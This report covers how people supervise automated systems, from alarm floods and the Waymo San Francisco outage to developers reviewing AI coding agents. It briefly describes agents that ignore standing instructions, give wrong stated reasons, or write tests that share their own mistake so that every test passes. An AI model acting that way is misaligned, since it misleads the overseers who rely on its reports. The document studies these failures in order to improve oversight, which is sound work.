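*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) identifies two fundamental properties of such systems. Observability means that users can see what the automated system is doing, and what it will do next, in relation to the state of the process. Directability means that users can redirect the system fluently when they see a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in both from the beginning. In their view, many combinations of people and machines work at all only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative machines. Even so, people tend to blame human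 error when such a combination performs badly.

Observability requires showing operators where a process is heading as well as its current state. If the steam valve is slowly clogging, as in the earlier example, a display that gives its position as 62 percent open is accurate, but it does not show that the valve will reach its limit by Friday. Directability requires letting operators change part of what the automation does without taking over the rest. Suppose an operator wants the controller to keep the temperature steady but leave the feed alone while a colleague repairs a pump. If he can only switch the controller off, he has to take over the temperature control as well.

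The researchers around Klein also drew up ten challenges for designers. They can be grouped by what the machine has to do:

| What the machine has to do | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Do its part, or signal that it can't | Enter into a basic compact |
| Show what it is doing | Be predictable; make its status and intentions obvious |
| Take account of what people are doing | Model their intentions and actions adequately; interpret their signals |
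| Accept changes | Be directable; take part in negotiating goals; support planning in which people and machines keep revising the plan together |
| Spare people attention and effort | Help direct attention to what matters; help keep down the cost of coordinating |

Observability and directability cover most of the second and fourth rows. Designers could have improved both a good deal with the technology of 2004. The third row was much harder to improve, because few machines at the time could even detect that an operator was busy.

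Some of the challenges also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits becomes harder to predict, so the operator may become less willing to adapt to the machine. Designers who want a machine to signal that it is in difficulty usually add an alarm at some threshold, but the alarm tends to sound either too early, and so too often, or too late to be useful. When designers added a sound that played whenever the automation was active, users generally removed it as a nuisance. Sarter and colleagues had more success with signals that pilots could feel, which kept them aware of changes in the automation without interrupting their work.

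Klein and colleagues also described a way to direct software agents, which are programs that act with some independence. People set limits on what an agent may do, and separate software enforces them. An agent at the plant might be free to change the feed by up to 5 percent but need permission for anything more. A faulty agent cannot exempt itself from its limit, and the operator can tighten the limit at once without rewriting the agent. However, the operator still needs a way to see when the agent is working badly.

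### What coordination costs during an outage

Coordination takes time and attention. *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) examines these demands among engineers who keep large web services running. Maguire was then a researcher at Ohio State University and worked closely with companies on how they respond to outages.

Her opening case began at 9:22 a.m., when a user of an online service asked in a chat channel whether others were seeing the same error message. Within minutes, 40 people replied that they were. An engineer on call had already opened an incident, and by 9:23 five people were checking logs and displays. At 9:25 they sent users a first notice, partly to slow the incoming reports. The responders proposed eight explanations and ruled out five in under seven minutes. Within ten minutes they had contacted the 4,700 users in the channel, asked the support teams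 of three related services for help, and grown to a group of ten.

Responders to an outage have to coordinate with each other as well as diagnose the fault. If they need a database specialist, for example, someone has to notice that the team lacks the skill, then find out who has it, who is available and how to reach that person. While they wait for an answer, the others may have to slow down or rearrange their own work. They also have to prepare a summary, collect screenshots, give the specialist access to the right tools and sort out any audio problems on the call. These steps would hardly count as work on a quiet day, but during an outage they can overload people who are already fully occupied.

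Companies have tried to limit the effort of coordination by appointing an incident commander, an idea they took from the emergency services. The commander directs the others and makes the urgent decisions. Maguire thought this could work when events moved slowly and few people were involved. In a fast and unfamiliar outage, the commander has to understand the technical problem in detail and also manage everyone working on it. Each task takes attention away from the other, so the commander can become a bottleneck.

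New responders add work for the others before they can help. If a newcomer asks for an update and ten people stop for three minutes to listen, the briefing takes half an hour of their combined time. A few responders therefore often move to a private channel to think without interruption. This helps them make progress, but the people left in the main channel no longer know what the smaller group is doing.

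In reviews after an outage, companies often treat private channels as a breach of protocol and try to prevent them. Maguire saw them as a sensible response to coordination that took too much effort. She recommended letting small groups form and helping them pass their findings back to the others. If engineers work out the cause in a private conversation, the record will also be incomplete, because a reviewer who reads only the official channel will see the correct explanation but not how they reached it.

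Chat software let the responders set up a new group in seconds, and it kept every message. But a specialist who joined late had to scroll through a dense list of messages to find out which explanations were still being considered and what the others had decided. Maguire considered such software nearly useless for making sense of an outage already under way. A reviewer has more time but the same trouble finding the important decisions in a complete record.

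Maguire based this account on observed incidents and companies' own reviews, so it is good evidence that coordination takes effort and of the forms that effort takes. Because she did not total the time responders spent on each activity, her article does not show whether coordination took a tenth of their effort or half of it, or how much effort a better tool would save.

### Whether a machine can be a teammate

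Much of this literature describes automation as a "team player", but some researchers object to the comparison. William Clancey argued in 2004 that coordination between people and software was too shallow to count as teamwork or collaboration, and he preferred to call the software an assistant. In his view, true collaborators have the kind of consciousness that lets them pursue a personal project, while software has only a job or a problem to solve.

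Klein and colleagues were sympathetic to this, and accepted that no machine existing at the time or foreseeable could enter fully into a basic compact. They thought some machines might eventually take part as a young child does, taking words literally and anticipating poorly. They kept the language of teamwork because they thought it could lead designers to build machines that surprised people less often.

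One of their examples, now outdated, is that navigation services could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which roads and landmarks the driver knows. An AI agent can now ask the driver about this and use the answers, so the objection that machines cannot hold the necessary conversation is much weaker.

The objection that programs cannot make commitments still holds. Bob can reasonably hold Alice responsible if she agrees to lead the convoy and then drives off, but a program that crashes halfway through a task has broken no promise, and it may be unable to send any notice that it has stopped. An operator who thinks of the program as a teammate may count on a warning that nobody has built. The designer has to provide that warning another way, such as with a separate monitor that raises an alarm when the program's regular signal stops.

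In everyday use, people also do most of the work of coordinating with a machine, whereas two people would share it. Maguire noted that to keep a monitoring tool useful, engineers have to judge whether it suits the purpose, learn how it works, configure it, update their understanding when its makers add features, remove old settings and put up with alerts sent regardless of the situation. She suggested that anyone who had to do this much for a human colleague might have second thoughts.

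### Whether people's variability is an asset

If people routinely make up for what machines lack, trying to make people behave more uniformly could do harm. Dekker contrasted two views of human error. In the older view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat, so organisations protect the system through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline. In the newer view, an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system.

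*The ironies of human factors* develops the newer view into a criticism of the whole field. It contrasts what designers and managers assume people do (work as imagined) with what people actually do (work as done). The two always differ, because nobody can foresee every condition in which people will work. People handle unforeseen conditions by varying what they do, and Hollnagel and Dekker called this variability an "indispensable asset". Designers who suppress it remove something their own designs need to succeed.

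One of their examples is the anaesthetists' monitoring system described earlier. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed every channel, assigned the channels to a fixed window and opened that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to create it again each time.

The paper also discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training to fly the new model. The pilots did not know the software existed. Hollnagel and Dekker argued that this denied them the chance to develop the abilities they needed. The crashes illustrate both their argument and its limit, because people can adapt only to what they can find out about.

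Variation can also do harm. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, described a double bind in which operators can fail either by following a procedure when they needed to depart from it or by departing from it unsuccessfully. The officers of the *Crown Princess* adapted by raising the ship's turn limit to stop the alarms, and this made the ship's wandering worse. *The ironies of human factors* is an argument rather than a study and does not measure how often people's adaptations prevent or cause trouble, but it gives good reason not to treat every departure from a procedure as a mistake.

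The double bind makes it easy to judge an operator unfairly once the outcome is known. If the reactor overheats, a reviewer can blame him for departing from the procedure or, if he kept to it, for following it blindly. To judge the decision fairly, the reviewer needs to know what the operator could see at the time and why he thought the procedure did or did not fit.

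## How often a system should call a person

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, about five hours after an electrical storm disrupted the plant. According to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

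The alarms were one cause among several. The accident summary in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a shut control valve that the control system showed as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. But an operator has to compare readings to discover that such a valve is shut, and nobody can do much of that when a new alarm arrives every 2.4 seconds.

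Alarms multiply because people add them one at a time. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how designers add an alarm for each new way they think the process could go wrong, until so many sound in an emergency that their number itself causes failures. Each alarm may be sensible on its own, but operators have to deal with all of them together, when the demands on them are already escalating.

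### Limits on alarm rates

EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). Drawing on that guide and an American standard, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven the rate was 250 alarms in ten minutes.

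Emerson, which sells control systems, gives these as typical limits for one operator:

| Measure | Target | Take action above |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Under 288 | 432 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | 10 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | 5% |

A plant can come close to the daily alarm target and still miss the other targets badly. In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG, an oil and gas group concerned with human performance, reports that the plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, which is within Emerson's action limit even for a single operator. During one incident, the plant had 8,500 alarms, at a rate of 12 a minute.

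The operators there also routinely ignored alarms, which a daily rate only somewhat above the target does not explain well. People may ignore alarms at almost any rate if most require no action. A limit on the rate also does not help a company choose which alarms to keep. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), following EEMUA 191 may mean cutting the number of alarms to about a tenth, and companies struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of what the plant is doing.

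### Why most flags can be wrong

In *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that even a very sensitive warning system will produce mostly false alarms if the base rate of collisions, or how often they happen, is low enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated system takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A detector flags 95 percent of the harmful actions and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

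| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,790.2 | 9,790.7 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of about 209 flags, 9.5 are right, or 4.5 percent. The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful actions flagged and *f* for the share of harmless actions flagged, is:

chance that a flagged action is harmful = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

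Catching more of the harmful actions hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all ten, 4.8 percent of its flags would be correct. Halving the false alarms, from 2 percent of harmless actions to 1 percent, would raise the share to 8.7 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in a thousand.

A reviewer who approved every flagged action without reading it would be right more than 95 percent of the time, but would let through every harmful action the detector had found. A reviewer who sees ten flags a day would see a harmful action about once every two days and might well grow complacent, even though a flagged action is 45 times as likely to be harmful as an average one.

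### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth having when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs. The expected saving is the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches the error, times the loss if nobody does. A system should therefore escalate when:

chance of error × catch rate × loss > cost of review

Suppose a wrong action loses $5,000, a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, and a review costs $30. The system should escalate any action whose chance of error is above 30 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000), or 1 percent. The threshold moves with the loss:

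| Loss from an error | Escalate when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| $50 | 100%, so never |
| $500 | 10% |
| $5,000 | 1% |
| $50,000 | 0.1% |

If each harmful action causes a $5,000 loss, the detector in the earlier example is well worth using, even though 95 percent of its flags are wrong. Reviewing all 209 flags costs about $6,300. The reviewer catches 60 percent of the 9.5 harmful actions among them, which prevents $28,500 in losses.

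The calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the chance of error is the hardest to estimate. If the software estimates it at 0.5 percent for a kind of action that is wrong 2 percent of the time, cases that deserve a review will never reach anyone. A company can check the estimate by having people review a random sample of the actions the system did not escalate. It can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by mixing known errors into the real cases.

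The simple rule also leaves out the harm reviewers can do. If they wrongly block 5 percent of good actions, at a cost of $200 each, the average review costs about $10 more and the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent. Some losses are also hard to price. For an action that could kill someone, a company may prefer to require a review whatever the estimated chance of error.

### What a queue does to the reviewer

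The $30 covers the reviewer's time on one case but not the delay to other cases waiting in the queue. Suppose one reviewer takes four minutes per case on average, so she could finish 15 an hour without breaks. Suppose also that cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in minutes, is 60 ÷ (15 − cases arriving per hour).

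| Cases per hour | Share of her time taken up | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14.4 | 96% | 100 minutes |

Increasing the load from 12 cases an hour to 14.4 gives the reviewer 20 percent more work and makes each case take five times as long, including time spent waiting. She can handle 14.4 cases an hour on average, but they arrive unevenly. When several arrive at once, a queue forms, and she clears it very slowly because only 4 percent of her time is spare. She also can't use quiet minutes to work ahead on cases that haven't arrived.

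The 100 minutes is a long-run average. A reviewer who started each day with an empty queue would not usually reach it within an eight-hour shift. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average would be 52 minutes. A second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the 100 minutes to about five, but each reviewer would then be idle for half the day, and a manager looking at average workload would probably call that overstaffing.

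Each extra case also delays the others. At 12 cases an hour, an average of 4 cases are waiting or under review. At 13 an hour the average is 6.5, and at 14 it is 14. The thirteenth case each hour therefore adds 2.5 hours of delay in total, and the fourteenth adds 7.5 hours. If each minute of delay to a case costs 10 cents, the delays add $15 and $45 to the $30 cost of a review. The threshold for calling a person should then rise from 1 percent to 1.5 percent for the thirteenth case and 2.5 percent for the fourteenth. A system with a fixed threshold of 1 percent sends cases to a person without accounting for these delays.

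The reviewer may hurry when the queue is long. Suppose she cuts each review from four minutes to three, which lowers its cost to $22.50, but she then catches 30 percent of errors instead of 60. The threshold rises to 22.5 ÷ (0.3 × 5,000), or 1.5 percent. Reviewing any case with a chance of error between 1 and 1.5 percent now costs more than it saves, and these cases add to the queue that makes her hurry.

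Escalating more cases can even reduce the number of errors caught. Say a system sends a reviewer 10 cases an hour with an average 4 percent chance of error, and she catches 60 percent of the errors. In 100 hours there are 40 errors and she catches 24. The company then lowers the threshold, which adds 4 cases an hour, each with a 1.2 percent chance of error, still above the original test of 1 percent. She now sees about 45 errors in 100 hours, but if the heavier load reduces her catch rate to 45 percent, she catches only 20.

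These numbers are invented, and the size of the drop in the catch rate matters a lot. The HSE's summary and the 1993 experiment both support the direction of the effect. In the experiment, people with several tasks missed more failures than people who only monitored. Neither source gives a curve that a company could use, so a company would have to measure how its own reviewers' catch rate changes between quiet and busy hours.

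### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car's software is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to a person in a remote assistance centre. These workers answer requests but do not steer the cars or watch them continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The software can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

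Such a ratio can work if cars seldom request help and seldom do so at the same time. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation that began in February 2026. All seven declined to disclose how often those staff intervene.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car would sometimes request a person's confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They had worked in smaller outages.

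Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. It stated that some signals were out from noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Staff took longer to answer, and because the cars wait for an answer, some stood still at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

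Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo pointed out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The total also counts a two-minute pause the same as a forty-minute blockage. Without the number of requests or the length of the waits, it is impossible to tell whether there were slightly too few remote staff or far too few. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well.

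People trying to reach Waymo also had to queue. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo keeps for police and fire crews. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already busy because the emergency number received about 40 percent more calls than on an average day.

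A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold 10 minutes later. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that his first messages about blocked streets got a thumbs-up in reply, and that the chief executive confirmed in writing at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations were clear.

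The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledged that its records could not separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the street.

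During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. Calls were also slow outside emergencies. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources* (Wilkins, 2026) cites city data showing that calls from the city's traffic centre to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

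### Requests with a common cause

The queue calculation assumed that cases arrive independently, but in a power cut one event raises the same question for hundreds of cars. The alarms at Milford Haven also shared causes, as would the approval prompts from a hundred AI agents that lost access to the same database.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fleet of 800 cars normally sends 80 requests an hour, and four people can answer 120. When the traffic lights fail, each car meets five dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one in ten of them, which adds 400 requests an hour. The backlog grows by 360 an hour, and after the first hour the last car in the queue has a three-hour wait. Doubling the staff to eight would still leave the backlog growing by 240 an hour. In reality it would grow more slowly, because cars waiting for an answer would be stopped in the road and would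 meet no more dark signals.

If the cars asked at one dark signal in 200, there would be only 20 extra requests an hour, and the original four people could cope. Waymo later took roughly this approach. It told the commission that staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. One person's answer about the power cut can then serve the whole fleet. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that it can react sooner.

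A mistake in a shared answer also affects the whole fleet. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where treating the dead signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported a recall in November 2026 over the cars' handling of manually controlled intersections, though not in connection with the outage. A shared answer therefore needs exceptions, and the car should still call a person when it detects an officer in the road.

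Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help with questions that differ from car to car, such as how to get around a fallen tree, but they are an expensive way to answer the same question 400 times. They also couldn't help a car that cannot reach them, and the outage knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

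### When nobody answers

Even with good planning, some requests will get no answer in time. Designers have to decide beforehand what the system will do when that happens, and each of the obvious choices is wrong in some situations.

| If nobody answers, the system | Reasonable for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | A payment to an unknown supplier | A car in the middle of an intersection |
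| Goes ahead | A change that anyone can easily undo | Deleting the only copy of a file |
| Moves to a safer state | A reactor that can shut down cheaply | An aircraft in flight |
| Asks someone else | A question that one absent person would normally answer | An event that keeps everyone busy |

Waiting can cause problems for other people, even though it often looks cautious because the system does nothing. In San Francisco, those problems grew with every minute the cars waited.

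Designers can work out how long a system should wait in the same way as the threshold. Suppose a car has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong to cross, and a mistake would cost $50,000. The expected loss from crossing without an answer is then $50, and a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors would save $30 of that. If blocking the intersection costs $10 a minute, it is worth waiting up to three minutes for an answer. Only the remaining wait matters, so a car at the back of a 20-minute queue should not wait at all. The software therefore needs to know how long the queue is. When the possible harm is a death, few people would accept a dollar figure as the whole argument for crossing. If the car can safely move out of the way, that is better than either crossing or waiting.

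Several companies told Senator Markey's office that if a car cannot communicate with remote staff in time, it seeks a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Markey's office objected in its report that this assumes the car can get off the road without the help it requested. The time limit should run from the moment of the request until someone answers, because a car with a perfect connection to an overloaded centre is as stuck as one with no signal. The report discusses transmission delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds at length. These matter for advice about moving traffic, but in December the cars were waiting for minutes.

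The person called can also give a wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Self-driving car companies had assured a senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Such mistakes are more likely if staff at a busy centre hurry, so answering every request quickly is not enough.

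In San Francisco, asking someone else for help failed because the alternatives were overloaded too. At a city hearing, Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for delays both on the hotline and in remote assistance, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). A fallback needs its own staff, or at least some who are not drawn into the main queue.

New state rules partly address this. They require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and let local officials order driverless cars out of an area electronically, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The Department of Motor Vehicles approved the rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates the emergency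 provisions to 1 July. The 30-second rule came from Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, before the power cut (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). It covers calls from people and does not guarantee a response time when a car requests help from its own remote centre.

San Francisco asked the commission to go further and have companies write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, consult the city about the plans and test them in exercises. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thought regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. The case for testing is strong because a confirmation check that causes no trouble in a small outage can stop traffic in a large one, and the company may not discover this on an ordinary day.

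A company can also prevent some requests by taking cars off the road early. When a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo said it had followed the forecast and cut its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and the water disabled another, but fewer cars were on the road to need help. A power cut comes without a forecast, so the company would have to recall the cars as soon as the first signals fail. In December, the first signals failed five hours before the surge.

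## Supervising AI agents through approvals and reviews

Waymo's remote staff answer questions from cars they do not drive. Programmers who use AI agents have a similar job. The agent writes and runs code, and the programmer approves some of its steps and reviews the result. Most research so far on supervising AI agents concerns programmers, who adopted them early.

### From drafting to acting

The first widely used coding assistants only drafted. GitHub Copilot, for example, used a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) to suggest the next lines of code, and the programmer accepted, edited or rejected them. Studies found large gains in productivity from such tools, but others found that users lost time. To explain the losses, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, compared studies of these tools with older research on automation.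 They identified four causes:

| Cause of lost productivity | Example from programming |
|---|---|
| Users evaluate output instead of producing it | Programmers spent long periods checking suggested code, which some compared to proofreading |
| The tool restructures the work | Programmers wrote detailed comments to guide Copilot and deleted them afterwards |
| The tool interrupts | Long suggestions appeared when programmers already knew what they wanted to write |
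| Easy tasks get easier and hard tasks get harder | Copilot helped with repetitive code but put subtle errors into longer passages |

The last of these is what Wiener called clumsy automation. The shift to evaluation has lasted longest because it happens even when the tool is good. In one experiment that Simkute and colleagues cited, programmers using Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. Some Copilot users could not rely on intuition to locate bugs because they had not written the code. Endsley and Kiris had suggested a similar cause for the out-of-the-loop problem.

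Those experiments used early tools, and later evidence shows large increases in output. But agents have also made evaluation harder. Copilot's suggestions did nothing until the programmer accepted them, whereas an agent runs commands, changes files and contacts other computers. Its supervisor has to judge these actions as well as what it produces.

### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise AI agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve developers used agents every day, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers found four forms of oversight work.

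| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and it sometimes ignored instructions |
| Planning with the agent | Revised a plan together, split the task into small parts they could test | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
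| Monitoring during the run | Glanced at the log, noticed when a run took unusually long | The agent's stated reasons could be wrong, and correcting it midway often failed |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code, ran tests | They had not written the code, and had to review it again after every correction |

Much of this work happened before the agent started. One developer had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it might make an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it in another hours later. Planning in detail and keeping the parts small also meant less reviewing later.

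The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and the others skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspected that this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. These developers were therefore more like inspectors of a finished product than like Mackworth's observers. When they noticed an agent going astray, they could not reliably redirect it. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, so the agent lacked what Christoffersen and Woods called directability.

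Reviewing everything afterwards took too long, so developers used shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summary and the agent's stated reasons for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regarded these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. They did not measure how many errors got through, so the interviews cannot show which shortcuts are safe. Tests, for instance, can miss an error if whoever wrote them misunderstood the requirement. Suppose a developer asks for a program that charges a fee 30 days after a payment falls due, and the agent counts from the invoice date instead. If the agent also writes the tests, it may make the same mistake in them, and every test will pass.

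Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is probably the riskiest shortcut, because people then check least where they are least able to notice an error. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement helps if the agents make different mistakes, but agents with similar training may well make the same ones.

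Developers also reviewed agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. Some let agents run freely on prototypes. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on his team knowing exactly how the code worked.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. They were on separate teams, and the other five described similar experiences, but most participants worked at companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The researchers also asked what developers did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fell into these categories. The finding about monitoring may be the first to become outdated, because a developer who leaves an agent running for hours has more reason to check on it than one who gets the result in minutes.

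### A right answer from a wrong method

A reviewer who checks only the result can miss a serious error. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly, then average those across the group. Its final figures fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. They found the mistake when they examined its steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" because the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

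Suppose five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3. An agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 3, but only by luck, since the first fly would have given 1. Its result also doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before deciding whether the light had a real effect.

Another error was harder to see. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this shifts every label by one frame, but the program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

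Passi and Singh argued that effective oversight has four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the steps that matter.
- **Control:** the user can limit what the agent does and direct how it works.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop or correct it in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. But a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, and in the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into ways to intervene and some into control.

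A complete log does not provide such an account. Passi and Singh cited a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. The lead researcher at the laboratory checked an analysis of how flies walk much more quickly, by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, there is an error earlier in the analysis. The plot shows larger errors at a glance, though not a shift of one frame, and the person checking it must know how flies walk.

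Scientists testing agents found these cases by inspecting each run afterward, so the cases do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary research or how well anyone catches them during a run. Passi and Singh drew their framework of four conditions from their fieldwork and earlier research, and nobody has tested whether meeting the conditions prevents more failures. The fly case does show that an agent can reach an acceptable result through an unacceptable procedure.

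### Reviewing three times as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reviewing people do, which interviews and fieldwork cannot show. It studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before anyone adds them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

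Output per active developer doubled, from about 21 pull requests a month to 44. By the end, the company had labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
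|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

Nearly all of the drop in human review was in reviews with comments. The share of pull requests that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 percent in early 2025 to 21 percent by the end of the period. The number of pull requests more than tripled over that time, so the number with comments still rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept up their careful work and dealt with the additional load mostly by approving it. An approval without comment could still follow a careful reading, so the figures do not show how much code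 went unread.

The company's quality measures did not get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored change they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same place. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures would miss defects that surface later or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

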